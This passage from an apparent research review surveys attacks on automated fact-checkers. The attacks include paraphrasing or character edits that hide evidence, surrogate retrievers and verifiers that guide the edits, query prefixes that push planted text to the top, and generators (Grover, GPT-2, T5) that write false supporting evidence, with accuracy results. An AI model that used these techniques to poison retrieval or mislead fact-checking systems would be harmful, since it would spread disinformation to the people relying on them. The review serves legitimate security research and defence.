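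The attack lowered KGAT's accuracy from 89.0% to 51.0% on SUP claims and from 71.2% to 54.3% on REF claims. Of the verdicts that changed, 83.8% became NEI, which is the goal of a camouflaging attack. It did less damage than an attack using 12 look-alike characters, but it leaves no unusual characters for a filter to detect.

The attack fails when every candidate paraphrase keeps the fact that supports the claim. For example, for the true claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, the original sentence lists three producers and the distributor. The selected paraphrase drops two of the producers but keeps Fox 2000 Pictures, so it still supports the claim. R_A can only choose from the paraphrases PEGASUS generates, and PEGASUS has no information about which detail to omit. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest generating more candidates or training a model specifically to omit details.

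Both attacks need replace access, since KGAT can still use the original sentence if it remains in the collection. They also depend on the wording of the claim, because R_A scores each edit against one version of it. To test this, Abdelnabi and Fritz reworded the claims after the attack and kept only those for which the rewording alone had not changed KGAT's verdict. Accuracy on SUP claims recovered from 54.9% to 61.6% with the paraphrased evidence, but only from 27.0% to 27.6% with the look-alike characters. Accuracy on REF claims fell slightly further under both attacks. Most of the damage therefore remained after the claims were reworded, as it did when the attacker's retriever was not an exact copy of the victim's.

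### Raising the rank of planted text

Planted false text can only affect the verdict if the victim retrieves it, so an attacker can use R_A to maximise the retrieval score instead. In one of their planting attacks, Abdelnabi and Fritz generated 60 rewrites of each contradictory sentence and kept the one with the highest score. This raised the share of planted sentences that KGAT retrieved from 86.4% to 99.1%, and reduced its accuracy on REF claims from 53.8% to 43.7%. Selecting by score worked because earlier steps had masked the words that mattered most to the retrieval score, which often included the contradiction, and refilled the gaps to agree with the claim. A high R_A score alone could just as easily select a sentence that refutes the claim.

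Gradient-based token substitution goes further and uses the retriever to decide what to write. It ranks possible replacement tokens like the search for trigger words described earlier, but uses the gradient of the retrieval score instead of a verifier's loss. The attacker swaps in a token that should raise the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

The gradient depends on the retriever's internal weights, so the method needs white-box access to the victim's retriever. An attacker could calculate it on a surrogate instead, but the swaps would then have to raise the score on the victim's retriever too. The method also tends to damage the text, because a token that raises the score need not fit the sentence. Wu and colleagues give the example "The vaccine is sane and effective accord to the FAD." A language model or a human reader may well treat such a sentence as unreliable even if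 it ranks first.

### Search queries as a prefix

An easier method is to guess what the victim will search for and place those words in front of the false text. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on general RAG systems, uses the target question or claim itself. Wu and colleagues point out that a simple search for the claim's wording would expose such text. They instead reuse the short queries that a language model derived from the claim earlier in their attack to collect genuine passages. In the attack by He and colleagues, a language model predicts up to five queries for each sub-question that an agentic fact-checker might ask, and the attacker attaches one at random to each planted text. Neither method requires access to the victim's retriever.

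This works because BM25, the keyword-matching method, scores a passage by adding up a contribution from each query word that appears in it, with rarer words counting for more. Placing the query in the passage ensures that every query word appears, and the extra length lowers the score only slightly.

Dense retrievers convert the query and the passage into embeddings separately and compare them. If a passage's embedding were simply the average of the embeddings of its words, the score of a planted passage would be roughly

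sim(q, Q + T) ≈ α · sim(q, Q) + (1 − α) · sim(q, T)

Here q is the victim's real query, Q is the attacker's guess, T is the false text, and α is the share of the words that come from Q. If an eight-word guess precedes a 30-word text, α is about 0.2. If the false text alone has a similarity of 0.70 to the real query and the guess has a similarity of 0.95, the combined score is about 0.75, which would rank above a genuine passage that scores 0.73. The formula is a simplification, because in real models words affect one another, but it shows why the guess need not be exact and why a prefix has more effect on a short text.

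The weakness is also hard to remove, because a retriever is supposed to favour passages that resemble the query. A genuine article that opens with the same question gains the same advantage.

### How well prefixes work

Wu and colleagues planted one to five passages per claim in the collections of four fact-checking datasets and measured recall, the share of planted passages that reached the top five results. The table gives recall averaged over the five passage counts. The dense retrievers are Contriever, Contriever-ms (a version of Contriever trained further on search queries), and BGE-large, all of which compare embeddings by dot product.

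| Retriever | All datasets, no prefix | All datasets, with prefix | HealthVer, no prefix | HealthVer, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Contriever | 77% | 86% | 47% | 53% |
| Contriever-ms | 84% | 98% | 71% | 95% |
| BGE-large | 80% | 96% | 70% | 92% |

Planted text usually ranked well even without a prefix, since a passage written about a claim resembles it. BM25 retrieved every planted passage that had a prefix. When there were five, they filled all five places and left no room for genuine evidence. Wu and colleagues put the average improvement for dense retrievers at 82.4% to 95.7%, although their detailed results average closer to 81% and 93%.

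The exception is the original Contriever on HealthVer, a set of health claims, where the prefix added only six points. Wu and colleagues attribute the uneven HealthVer results to typing errors and informal wording in the claims, but this can't fully explain them, because the other retrievers handled the same claims well. Contriever's original training didn't use labelled search queries, which may make it less responsive to a short query at the start of a passage.

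The choice of prefix also determines which claims a planted passage affects. With detailed queries as prefixes, the retriever returned no planted passages for the wrong claim on three of the datasets, and only 0.8% on HealthVer. When Wu and colleagues replaced the detailed queries on HealthVer with broad keywords such as "COVID-19", the retriever returned passages written for other claims for 26% of claims. A broad prefix could let an attacker affect many related claims with the same text, but with less control over which ones.

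Agentic systems are a harder test because they write their own queries. He and colleagues compared predicted queries with the PoisonedRAG method of attaching the whole claim, and measured the share of retrieved evidence that was planted. With planted texts equal to 8% of the genuine ones, or about 66 per claim on average, predicted queries raised that share from 83.8% to 95.1% on DEFAME and from 66.0% to 82.7% on InFact. The attack success rate (ASR) also rose, from 49.4% to 63.6% on DEFAME and from 47.8% to 59.9% on InFact.

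At a rate of 1%, or about eight texts per claim, predicting the queries made almost no difference to retrieval. The planted share rose from 64.4% to 64.8% on DEFAME and from 24.6% to 25.4% on InFact. The attack divides its texts among as many as ten sub-questions, so each search may have had too few planted texts to find, even if they matched it well.

Even the plain claim works well as a prefix if the system searches for the claim itself. At the 1% rate, the planted share on a simple RAG system was 52.2% for an attack with no prefix and 69.1% for PoisonedRAG. On InFact, which searches for answers to sub-questions, the shares were 20.5% and 24.7%.

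Wu and colleagues left gradient-based attacks out of their comparison because their attacker has no access to the retriever, so their experiments don't show whether prefixes raise text higher in the ranking than gradient-based substitution would. The advantage of prefixes is that they need less access and leave the false text readable.

There is less evidence about reranking, in which a second model reorders or filters the passages that the first one finds. Wu and colleagues tested a related defence, in which a language model groups the retrieved passages and selects the answer from the group it rates most reliable. On FEVER, this reduced their attack's success rate from 63% to 33%, but they don't report how it affected the position of the planted passages.

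KGAT's BERT ranker is a more direct comparison, because many search systems rerank results with the same kind of model, one that reads the query and the text together. It retrieved 95.2% of the sentences that Abdelnabi and Fritz had rewritten to agree with false claims, and 70.1% of those that a generator had written from scratch. A ranker of this kind therefore does little to exclude false text that is on topic. None of these sentences had a search query attached, however, and these studies did not test how such a ranker responds to a query prefix.

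## The attacker's entailment verifier

A retriever's score shows whether a sentence is about the claim, but not which verdict the sentence supports. An attacker needs their own verifier, V_A, to predict the verdict. Abdelnabi and Fritz used one in three camouflaging attacks. In each, they altered a relevant sentence to make V_A less likely to return the correct verdict, then tested whether the alteration also worked on the victim.

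### Training a surrogate

Abdelnabi and Fritz built V_A by fine-tuning the smaller "base" version of BERT or RoBERTa for four epochs (passes through the training data). V_A takes a claim and one evidence sentence and gives a probability for each of the three verdicts. For SUP and REF claims, the training sentences came from FEVER's recorded evidence. For NEI claims, which have no recorded evidence, they used the three sentences that a retriever ranked highest. These sentences are on topic but don't settle the claim, so they are harder to distinguish from real evidence than random sentences would be.

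Unlike KGAT, V_A can't combine evidence sentences. The Al Jardine claim needs two sentences to verify, so V_A should return NEI for either one alone, and therefore can't show which words matter to the combined verdict.

This limitation affects few claims in FEVER. Liu and colleagues found that 85.3% of the supported and refuted claims in the development set need only one piece of evidence. Using sentences from the ESIM ranker, a BERT verifier that judged each sentence separately was right on 73.30% of development claims, and KGAT was right on 75.51%. A surrogate that evaluates single sentences can therefore come close to KGAT's accuracy. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested only FEVER, and such a surrogate might be much less useful to an attacker on a dataset where most verdicts depend on several sources.

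The surrogate also needs less data than the victim. When Abdelnabi and Fritz gave the attacker a random tenth of FEVER's training set, or about 14,500 claims, accuracy under the camouflaging attacks they tested changed by at most about 3.5 percentage points.

### Finding the words that matter

An attacker who can change only a few words has to choose them well. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, score each word by hiding it and measuring how much the model's support for the correct verdict falls:

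I(w) = o_y(s) − o_y(s without w)

Here s is the sentence, w is the word, and o_y is the model's output for the correct verdict y. Abdelnabi and Fritz treat this output as a probability. "Without w" means a blank replaces the word, so the sentence keeps its length.

For example, the claim might be that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, with the evidence "Soul Food is a 1997 film released by Fox 2000 Pictures." V_A might then give SUP a probability of 0.94. The numbers in this example are invented.

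| Hidden word | Probability of SUP | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| released | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Soul | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 1997 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.95 | −0.01 |

An attacker who can change only two words would choose "Fox" and "released". Changing "1997" would have almost no effect, because the claim doesn't mention a date. Scoring all 11 words takes 12 queries, one for the full sentence and one for each word. These queries go to the attacker's own model, so the victim's operator can't see them.

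The method can miss a fact that appears twice. If the sentence named the studio in two places, hiding either mention would leave the other visible, so both would get a low score.

Li and colleagues tested how much ranking words by importance helps the attack, using a BERT model trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model judges whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, much as a verifier judges evidence and a claim. Its accuracy was 85.1% before the attack. Replacing the most important words first reduced it to 7.9%, compared with 20.2% for words in random order and 27.2% for the least important words first. Ranking also reduced the share of words changed from 12.2% with random order to 8.8%. Most of the drop in accuracy thus came from the search for harmful replacements, and ranking made that search more efficient.

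### Swapping in near-synonyms

The first camouflaging attack, lexical variation, comes from Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018). In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, they replaced words with near-synonyms until an entailment model changed its answer. The attack doesn't use importance scores.

The replacements come from GloVe, a set of embeddings in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. Antonyms often occur in similar contexts too, so Alzantot and colleagues first adjusted the embeddings to bring synonyms together. For a chosen word, the attack takes up to eight close neighbours, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding text, and inserts the one that most increases the probability of the verdict the attacker wants.

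A genetic search then combines these replacements. It begins with 60 versions of the sentence, each with one word changed. The versions that come closest to the desired verdict are the most likely to be chosen as parents. Each new version takes words at random from two parents and then has another word replaced. The search stops when a version gets the desired verdict, or after 20 rounds. With these settings, Alzantot and colleagues changed the answer on 70% of the entailment examples that their model had originally judged correctly, editing only the sentence that corresponds to a claim.

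Abdelnabi and Fritz applied the method to evidence, with RoBERTa as V_A, searching for changes that would turn SUP into REF and REF into SUP. KGAT's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 68.9% on SUP claims and from 71.2% to 65.4% on REF claims. This was the smallest effect of any camouflaging attack they tested.

This may be partly because the attack picks words at random, favouring those with many near neighbours, while the decisive word in a FEVER sentence is often a name, which has few synonyms. In one published example, the evidence for a claim about Ann Richards's political career describes her as the second female governor of Texas. The edited version, which a human editor would probably revert at once, has "daughters governors du Texas" and turns "one liners" into "eden liners". It still keeps "Richards", "Texas" and a recognisable form of "governor".

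Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) also combine a genetic algorithm with GloVe replacements in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, but they attack general text classifiers.

### Using a language model to propose words

GloVe gives a word the same neighbours in every sentence. The second attack, contextualized replace, follows Li and colleagues in using a masked language model, which is trained to predict missing words from their context. The attacker uses an off-the-shelf BERT, without fine-tuning, to generate replacement words, and a second BERT model, V_A, to rank the original words and test the replacements.

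Li and colleagues leave the original word in place when they use the model to generate substitutes. If they hid "cat" in "I like the cat", the model might produce "dog" just as readily. When "cat" is visible, the substitutes tend to stay closer to the original meaning.

The attack then works down the list of important words. For each word, it tries the proposed replacements and stops if one changes V_A's verdict. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most reduces support for the correct verdict and moves on to the next word. Abdelnabi and Fritz allowed it to change at most 15% of the tokens in a sentence.

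This was much more effective than lexical variation, reducing KGAT's accuracy to 50.7% on SUP claims and 59.7% on REF claims. In the original experiments, Li and colleagues also needed fewer queries, averaging 19 per example on the MNLI sentences that correspond to claims, compared with 692 for the genetic search.

The edited sentences read better, but many contain errors or change the original meaning. In one case, the evidence describes James VI and I as "a major advocate of a single parliament for England and Scotland". The attack turned this into "a broad activist of a single legislature for Britain and Ireland", which is a different proposal. In another, it replaced "Lai" in "My Lai Massacre" with a comma.

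Li and colleagues' own evaluation also suggests that many of the edits change the meaning. They showed people 100 original and 100 edited MNLI pairs, and the majority judgement matched the original label for 90% of the original pairs but only 70% of the edited ones. These cases inflate the success rate as a measure of the model's errors, but they still serve an attacker who only wants the evidence to stop supporting the claim.

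The edits don't transfer perfectly between models. When Li and colleagues gave edited MNLI pairs to a model other than the one they had attacked, it still labelled between 43% and 60% of them correctly. But an attack on KGAT can succeed without transfer, because an edit may also keep KGAT from retrieving the sentence. KGAT retrieved only 30.3% of the sentences altered by contextualized replace, so in most cases its verifier never received the sentence that had misled V_A.

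### Invisible edits with a verifier as guide

The third attack uses the hidden character changes described in the previous section, but with a verifier to choose them. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, developed these edits to mislead language models without visibly changing the text. Abdelnabi and Fritz used differential evolution again, this time to find

x* = argmin o_y(x)

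where x is any version of the sentence within the budget of changes. The search now minimises V_A's support for the correct verdict instead of the retrieval score.

They tried look-alike characters, reordering codes and deletion codes, each with a budget of five changes per sentence. The table compares these attacks with the two word-replacement attacks.

| Attack guided by V_A | SUP accuracy | REF accuracy | Changed verdicts that became NEI | Edited sentences still retrieved |
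|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% | – | – |
| Lexical variation | 68.9% | 65.4% | 73.6% | 42.1% |
| Contextualized replace | 50.7% | 59.7% | 69.3% | 30.3% |
| Look-alike characters | 39.6% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 55.2% |
| Reordering codes | 37.8% | 49.5% | 81.8% | 55.1% |
| Deletion codes | 38.9% | 49.7% | 79.4% | 60.5% |

The three hidden edits did about equal damage, and each did more than either form of word replacement. These edits can make any word unreadable to the model, including a name with no synonyms, and the result doesn't have to be fluent. KGAT still retrieved more than half of the edited sentences, so much of the damage must have occurred in its verifier.

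The attack also remained effective when the attacker knew less about the victim's retriever. With look-alike characters, KGAT's accuracy on SUP claims was 43.1% when the attacker used ESIM instead of the victim's BERT ranker to choose which sentences to edit. In the earlier test with reworded claims, accuracy rose only from 41.1% to 44.8%. But this attack also needs replace access. When the original sentences stayed in the collection, accuracy on SUP claims was 88.3%, almost the same as with no attack.

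Changing the victim model had a larger effect. The same five look-alike characters lowered the accuracy of a RoBERTa-large version of KGAT on SUP claims from 91.5% to 60.6%. Abdelnabi and Fritz attribute the attack's weaker effect on this version to the models' different vocabularies. RoBERTa divides text into tokens differently from BERT, so a character that makes a word unrecognizable to one model may do less harm to the other.

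Current language models may also be harder to mislead this way. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models often recognise a look-alike character and treat it as the original, although some substitutions still mislead them. Converting such characters back before the text reaches the model would prevent the problem.

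### Why the verdict usually becomes NEI

Between 69% and 84% of the changed verdicts became NEI, even though lexical variation is meant to produce the opposite verdict and any wrong verdict counts as a success for the other two attacks.

Removing support for a claim is much easier than creating evidence against it. To refute "Fox 2000 Pictures released *Soul Food*", a sentence must contradict it, for example by naming a different studio. Deleting the studio's name from a supporting sentence is enough to remove the support. Most random changes to the important words will also remove it, but very few will introduce a plausible rival studio.

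The victim's retriever adds to this, because an edit that damages a name or a main verb also makes the sentence look less relevant. If the sentence drops out of the top five, KGAT judges the claim from the remaining sentences, which are often about the right subject but don't settle the question. KGAT's training included NEI claims paired with highly ranked sentences like these, so it has learned to predict NEI.

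Word replacement produced the opposite verdict more often than hidden characters did. Of the verdicts that contextualized replace changed, about 31% went from SUP to REF or the reverse, compared with 16% for look-alike characters. A new word can state a different fact, as "Britain and Ireland" does, while making a word unreadable usually only removes information.

For an attacker, an NEI verdict is a partial success, because it removes the support from a true claim or the warning from a false one without reversing the verdict. An attacker who needs a false claim marked SUP has to supply evidence in its favour, which these edits rarely do.

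### Comparing the verifier with the retriever

Abdelnabi and Fritz used either the verifier or the retriever to guide look-alike character edits, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two models. With up to five changes per sentence, KGAT's accuracy on SUP claims was 39.6% under the verifier-guided attack and 62.3% under the retriever-guided one. With up to 12 changes, the retriever-guided attack lowered it to 25.9%. The three results were in the same order on REF claims.

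A retriever-guided attack tends to target words that the sentence shares with the claim, even prepositions, while a verifier-guided attack can also target a word that isn't in the claim but determines whether the sentence supports it. This precision matters most when the attacker can make only a few changes. With 12 changes, the retriever-guided attack can damage enough shared words to remove most sentences from the retrieval results.

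The comparison between five and 12 changes favours the larger budget. Abdelnabi and Fritz report verifier-guided attacks with 12 changes on three other victims, but not on their main one. The first of the three, CorefBERT, is KGAT with a verifier trained to track when different words refer to the same thing. The other two use the larger RoBERTa model.

| Victim | SUP accuracy, no attack | Verifier-guided, 12 changes | Retriever-guided, 12 changes |
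|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 87.5% | 33.6% | 26.6% |
| KGAT with RoBERTa | 91.5% | 49.7% | 36.4% |
| CorefRoBERTa | 92.2% | 52.0% | 37.0% |

The retriever guided the attack better on all three, and also for REF claims. Raising the verifier-guided attack's budget from five changes to 12 lowered SUP accuracy on CorefBERT only from 39.9% to 33.6%, so most of the attack's effect came from the first five.

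However, two features of the experiment favor the retriever-guided attack. It edited all five retrieved sentences, while the verifier-guided attack edited only those that V_A had first classified correctly. The victim could therefore still use any sentence that V_A had misclassified. The RoBERTa victims also probably kept KGAT's BERT ranker, since Liu and colleagues used it with their own RoBERTa version. If so, the retriever-guided edits were tested against the model they were designed for, while the verifier-guided edits were tested against a different one. CorefBERT is the fairer test, and there the retriever-guided attack's advantage was seven points.

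Even with these reservations, the results show that an attacker can hide evidence without a verifier. A verifier lets the attacker do similar damage with fewer changes. When the changes are invisible, their number matters little to a human reader, but software that looks for unusual characters has fewer to find in a sentence with five than in one with 12. The number matters more when the attacker replaces whole words, because readers can see every substitution.

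The paraphrasing attack in the previous section also edits visible text, but it needs no verifier. It did about as much damage as contextualized replace on SUP claims and more on REF claims, with fewer mistakes in the text. Contextualized replace and the other verifier-guided attacks also needed a retriever to find the sentences, so for camouflaging, a verifier is an additional model the attacker needs, not a substitute for the retriever.

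A verifier is harder to replace when the attacker generates new evidence and must choose among many candidates, because a sentence that refutes the claim can be as relevant as one that supports it.

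## The attacker's text generator

An attacker needs a text generator to plant false evidence for many claims. Published attacks either use an off-the-shelf generator, giving it little more than the claim as input, or fine-tune one on fact-checking data.

### Whole articles from a headline

*Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) tests an off-the-shelf generator. Its first attack, AdvAdd (adversarial addition), uses Grover, a language model trained on news articles. Grover takes a headline and a publication's web address and writes a matching article. Du and colleagues used the claim as the headline and Wikipedia as the publication, generated ten articles per claim, and split them into paragraphs. They added the paragraphs to the victim's collection and left the genuine text in place. The attack needs no surrogate or training,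 but it does use the exact wording of the claim.

Du and colleagues attacked three systems: KGAT, CorefBERT and MLA. They targeted only the refuted (REF) and unverifiable (NEI) claims in FEVER's development set.

| Victim | REF accuracy before | REF accuracy after | NEI accuracy before | NEI accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT | 72.5% | 42.5% | 69.0% | 15.6% |
| CorefBERT | 74.0% | 39.6% | 72.1% | 17.5% |
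| MLA | 78.7% | 71.8% | 73.1% | 31.9% |

Most of the changed verdicts became supported (SUP), as intended. The attack affected NEI claims more than REF claims, although the victims retrieved about as much planted text for both. Unlike NEI claims, REF claims have genuine evidence that counters the planted text.

Planted sentences also push genuine ones out of the top five, which could lower accuracy regardless of the planted sentences' content. To measure this effect, Du and colleagues replaced the planted sentences with random ones from Wikipedia. KGAT's accuracy then fell by 6.6 points on REF claims and 7.7 on NEI claims, compared with 30.1 and 53.4 under the attack, so most of the damage came from the content of the planted text.

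The attack also worked better because Grover wrote about the specific claim. When Du and colleagues instead added 74 million online news documents that matched keywords in the claims, KGAT's overall accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 67.1%, whereas AdvAdd reduced it to 29.0%. Few journalists have a reason to publish falsehoods about the subjects of FEVER claims, so this comparison doesn't show that machines write more convincing falsehoods than people do.

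MLA's resistance on REF claims seems to come largely from its retriever, which its developers trained to reject irrelevant sentences from the same pages as the evidence. Such sentences are harder to rule out than random ones. When Du and colleagues paired MLA's verifier with KGAT's retriever, accuracy on REF claims under attack fell from 71.8% to 23.4%. Some of that fall may come from the mismatch, since a verifier can adapt during training to the sentences its own retriever returns. Du and colleagues don't report how the mixed system performed without an attack.

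AdvAdd also worked on scientific claims, even though Grover wrote poor scientific text. One published excerpt, about diabetes in India, contains the figure "-9 145 trillion". SciFact is a set of claims that systems check against the abstracts of scientific papers. The attack reduced three systems' scores for labelling these abstracts from 51–58 to 26–41. On false claims from CovidFact, a set of claims about COVID-19, it reduced one system's accuracy from 83.8% to 69.4%.

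People had trouble spotting the machine-written FEVER texts. Du and colleagues showed crowd workers five pieces of evidence for each of 1,000 claims and asked which ones a machine had written. The workers found 23.6% of the machine-written pieces, and fewer than half of the pieces they picked were machine-written.

Grover copied about 20% of claims outright, which makes some of AdvAdd's success less impressive. Asked for an article headed "Tilda Swinton is a vegan", for example, it produced that same sentence as evidence. The attacked systems were wrong more often on the copied claims. Du and colleagues acknowledge that copying might inflate the results but say it doesn't change their conclusions.

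### Adding the claim to an existing article

Their second attack, AdvMod (adversarial modification), adds an altered version of the claim to existing articles on the subject. One variant of the attack paraphrases the claim with PEGASUS, the off-the-shelf model that Abdelnabi and Fritz later used to paraphrase evidence. The other, KeyReplace, changes numbers, substitutes antonyms and replaces names with similar ones, which doesn't require a large generator. It serves as a baseline because the result should be irrelevant to the claim.

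For the claim that Damon Albarn's debut album came out in 2011, PEGASUS generated "His debut album was released in 2011." KeyReplace generated text about a debut by "Matt Coldplay" in the year 202. The table shows KGAT's accuracy after each kind of addition and after Du and colleagues added the claim itself.

| Text added to the articles | REF accuracy | NEI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 69.0% |
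| KeyReplace sentence | 68.9% | 16.7% |
| PEGASUS paraphrase | 51.7% | 22.7% |
| The claim itself | 23.8% | 0.02% |

Adding the claim itself did the most damage and requires no model. An attacker can therefore mislead KGAT without a generator, but needs one to produce text that an editor or a simple search for the claim's wording won't catch.

The KeyReplace result on NEI claims is odd, since a sentence about Matt Coldplay gives no information about Damon Albarn. KGAT may respond to wording that resembles the claim when it has no better evidence. CorefBERT and MLA were less susceptible and had about 40% accuracy on the same claims.

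### Training on true claims

Abdelnabi and Fritz wanted a generator that would support a false claim without repeating it. Ideally, they would have trained it on false claims paired with evidence that supports them, but FEVER has no such pairs. A generator that rewrites evidence would need training examples that each contain a false claim, the sentence that refutes it, and a version of that sentence that supports the claim.

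They solved this problem with distant supervision, which means training on substitutes for the missing examples. FEVER's training set has about 80,000 SUP claims, paired with the evidence that supports them. A generator can learn from these pairs to write a sentence that agrees with a given claim. Because every claim in the training data is true, the generator doesn't learn to check whether a claim is false. Given a false claim, it tends to write supporting evidence in the same way.

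The rewriting attack adapts a method for correcting false claims. In *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021), Thorne and Vlachos masked parts of a claim and trained a model to fill the gaps so that the claim agreed with the evidence. Abdelnabi and Fritz reversed this by changing the evidence to agree with the claim. *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors* (2023) notes that researchers typically train such correctors on FEVER's supported claims too, so an attacker can reuse both the method and the training data.

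### Rewriting evidence to agree with the claim

Claim-aligned rewriting has two steps:

s′ = Mask(s)

s̃ = Corr(c, s′)

Here s is the evidence sentence, s′ is the same sentence with its most important words blanked out, c is the claim, and s̃ is the rewritten sentence. Corr, the corrector, is a fine-tuned version of T5, a model that turns one text into another.

During training, T5 receives a true claim and a sentence of evidence with some words masked, and has to restore the original sentence. The masked words tend to be the ones that support the claim, so the claim often contains the missing information, and T5 learns to take it from the claim. In the attack, the claim is false and the masked sentence comes from evidence that refutes it, but T5 still fills the blanks from the claim.

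For example, one REF claim calls Telemundo an English-language television network. The Wikipedia sentence describes it as a Spanish-language network and names its owner. The rewritten sentence begins "Telemundo is an English language television network owned by Comcast". It also changes the name of the Comcast division, which is irrelevant to the claim. The attack probably makes this extra change because it masks 13 tokens in each sentence, while the contradiction may depend on only one or two.

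Choosing the right words to mask is essential, because if the mask had missed "Spanish", the sentence would still have refuted the claim. In the original correction task, Thorne and Vlachos found that poorly placed masks led to vague or invented text, or left the error in place. Abdelnabi and Fritz chose the words with their surrogate verifier, V_A, using importance scores similar to those in their word-replacement attack. A second version uses only the surrogate retriever, R_A, and masks the words whose removal most reduces the retrieval score.

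The results vary in quality. For a false claim that the football club Juventus rejected its traditional striped kit in 1903, T5 changed "has traditionally worn" to "hasn't worn" and kept most of the sentence. For a claim that Charles Manson had been proven innocent, it wrote that he was innocent "of all crimes of which he was acquitted". The wording supports the claim but would probably seem strange to a human reader.

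### Writing new evidence from the claim

Rewriting suits REF claims because the existing evidence contradicts them, and the attacker can reverse that contradiction. For NEI claims there may be no closely relevant sentence to rewrite, so Abdelnabi and Fritz also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write evidence from the claim alone. They call this attack supporting generation. Each training example is a true claim, a separator and a sentence of supporting evidence. In the attack, GPT-2 is given a false or unverifiable claim and the separator, and it writes supporting evidence to follow them.

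Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 would be more likely to continue the claim than to write evidence for it, and its style would differ from Wikipedia's. The fine-tuned version's evidence for the Tilda Swinton claim refers to "Swinton's work as a vegan and as a journalist", which is still invented but less obvious than a copy of the claim. The attack needs no retriever because it doesn't edit existing text.

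The same GPT-2 model can also camouflage evidence, in an attack called omitting generate. The attacker prompts it with the original evidence sentence instead of a claim, and it generates 20 candidate sentences on a related topic. The attacker then replaces the original with the candidate that R_A ranks lowest, since that one is more likely to omit the relevant fact.

One REF claim dates Damon Albarn's debut album to 2011. The original evidence covers his upbringing, his school and the release of his band's first album in 1991. The replacement still mentions east London, but as his birthplace instead of a place where he grew up. It also includes a made-up story about someone discovering him when he was seven, and it doesn't mention an album.

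Omitting generate reduced KGAT's accuracy from 89.0% to 29.9% on SUP claims and from 71.2% to 46.8% on REF claims. The paraphrasing attack reduced them to 51.0% and 54.3%. GPT-2 can leave the fact out more easily than a paraphrase can because it doesn't have to preserve the original meaning. But it replaces true statements with invented ones, which an editor who knows the subject could notice, while a paraphrase that only leaves something out adds no false statements. Like the other camouflaging attacks, omitting generate needs replace access.

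### What filtering adds

Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested their planting attacks with filtering. They generated 60 candidates per sentence for rewriting and 160 per claim for supporting generation. For supporting generation, they kept two candidates per claim, excluding exact copies of the claim. The verifier-based filter selects the text with the highest probability of SUP under V_A. The retriever-only version of rewriting selects the text with the highest R_A score.

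The table shows KGAT's accuracy on REF claims, which was 71.2% before any attack. The original evidence stayed in the collection.

| Attack | REF accuracy, unfiltered | REF accuracy, filtered | Planted text retrieved, unfiltered | Planted text retrieved, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with V_A | 51.2% | 38.4% | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Rewriting with R_A only | 53.8% | 43.7% | 86.4% | 99.1% |
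| Supporting generation | 61.2% | 42.0% | 70.1% | 85.7% |

Filtering helped supporting generation most. The attack lowered REF accuracy by 10 points without the filter and by 29 with it. The difference was larger on NEI claims, where accuracy fell from 72.4% to 60.5% without the filter and to 32.2% with it. Without the filter, GPT-2 often generated sentences only loosely connected to the claim.

Even a weak generator can produce a good sentence given enough attempts. Suppose only one GPT-2 sentence in 20 clearly supports the claim. If the samples were independent, the chance that at least one of 160 would do so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶⁰, or more than 99.9%. In practice the samples resemble one another and V_A makes mistakes, but filtering still makes an occasionally successful generator succeed fairly often.

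For rewriting, filtering with V_A left the share of retrieved sentences almost unchanged, so the improvement must have come from sentences that were more effective against KGAT's verifier. The improvement from filtering with R_A probably came largely from better retrieval. Neither filter requires an extra model for rewriting, because the attacker has already used the same surrogate to choose the masks, but V_A is an extra model for supporting generation.

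Checking and revising drafts also improves more recent attacks that use prompted language models. Wu and colleagues report that their trial verdicts raised success rates by 20% to 24% over unoptimised attacks such as PoisonedRAG, although their main comparison with PoisonedRAG shows average gains of 8% to 14%. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), plain fabricated evidence lowered GPT-5's accuracy on real-world misinformation only from 96.0% to 94.0%, but evidence refined once lowered it to 63.6%.

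### Grover and the fine-tuned generators compared

Against KGAT, the best rewriting attack reduced accuracy on REF claims to 38.4%, compared with 42.4% for AdvAdd. On NEI claims, AdvAdd was much stronger, reducing accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 32.2% for filtered supporting generation.

The attacks planted very different amounts of text, however. Abdelnabi and Fritz added two sentences per claim and described AdvAdd as adding ten paragraphs. AdvAdd's figure may have been higher, because Du and colleagues describe ten whole articles, and their 995,829 generated documents come to about 50 for each claim in the development set. The extra text gave the retriever more chances to find something useful, although AdvAdd remained almost as strong on NEI claims when only one planted sentence could reach the verifier.

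Copying also helps Grover in this comparison, since the filter for supporting generation excluded exact copies. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that evidence from their fine-tuned GPT-2 was closer to real evidence in its similarity to the claim. Realism conflicted somewhat with success. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the data made supporting generation more effective, apparently because the sentences became simpler and agreed with the claim more directly.

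The attacks did not depend much on the wording of the claim. When Abdelnabi and Fritz reworded the claims after planting the evidence, KGAT's accuracy fell by a further one to three points. The attacks also worked on three other systems, including two built on the larger RoBERTa model. Rewriting left REF accuracy on these systems between 37% and 45%, and supporting generation left it between 40% and 45%. Unlike look-alike characters, a fluent false sentence doesn't rely on how the victim splits text into tokens.

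### Negated claims and conflicting details

These generators have difficulty with negated claims. For the REF claim that Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, GPT-2 produced a sentence describing her as "a teacher and writer", which refutes the claim it was supposed to support. Language models of that period often handled negation poorly, and the words "Janet Leigh" and "writing" probably influenced the output more than "incapable" did.

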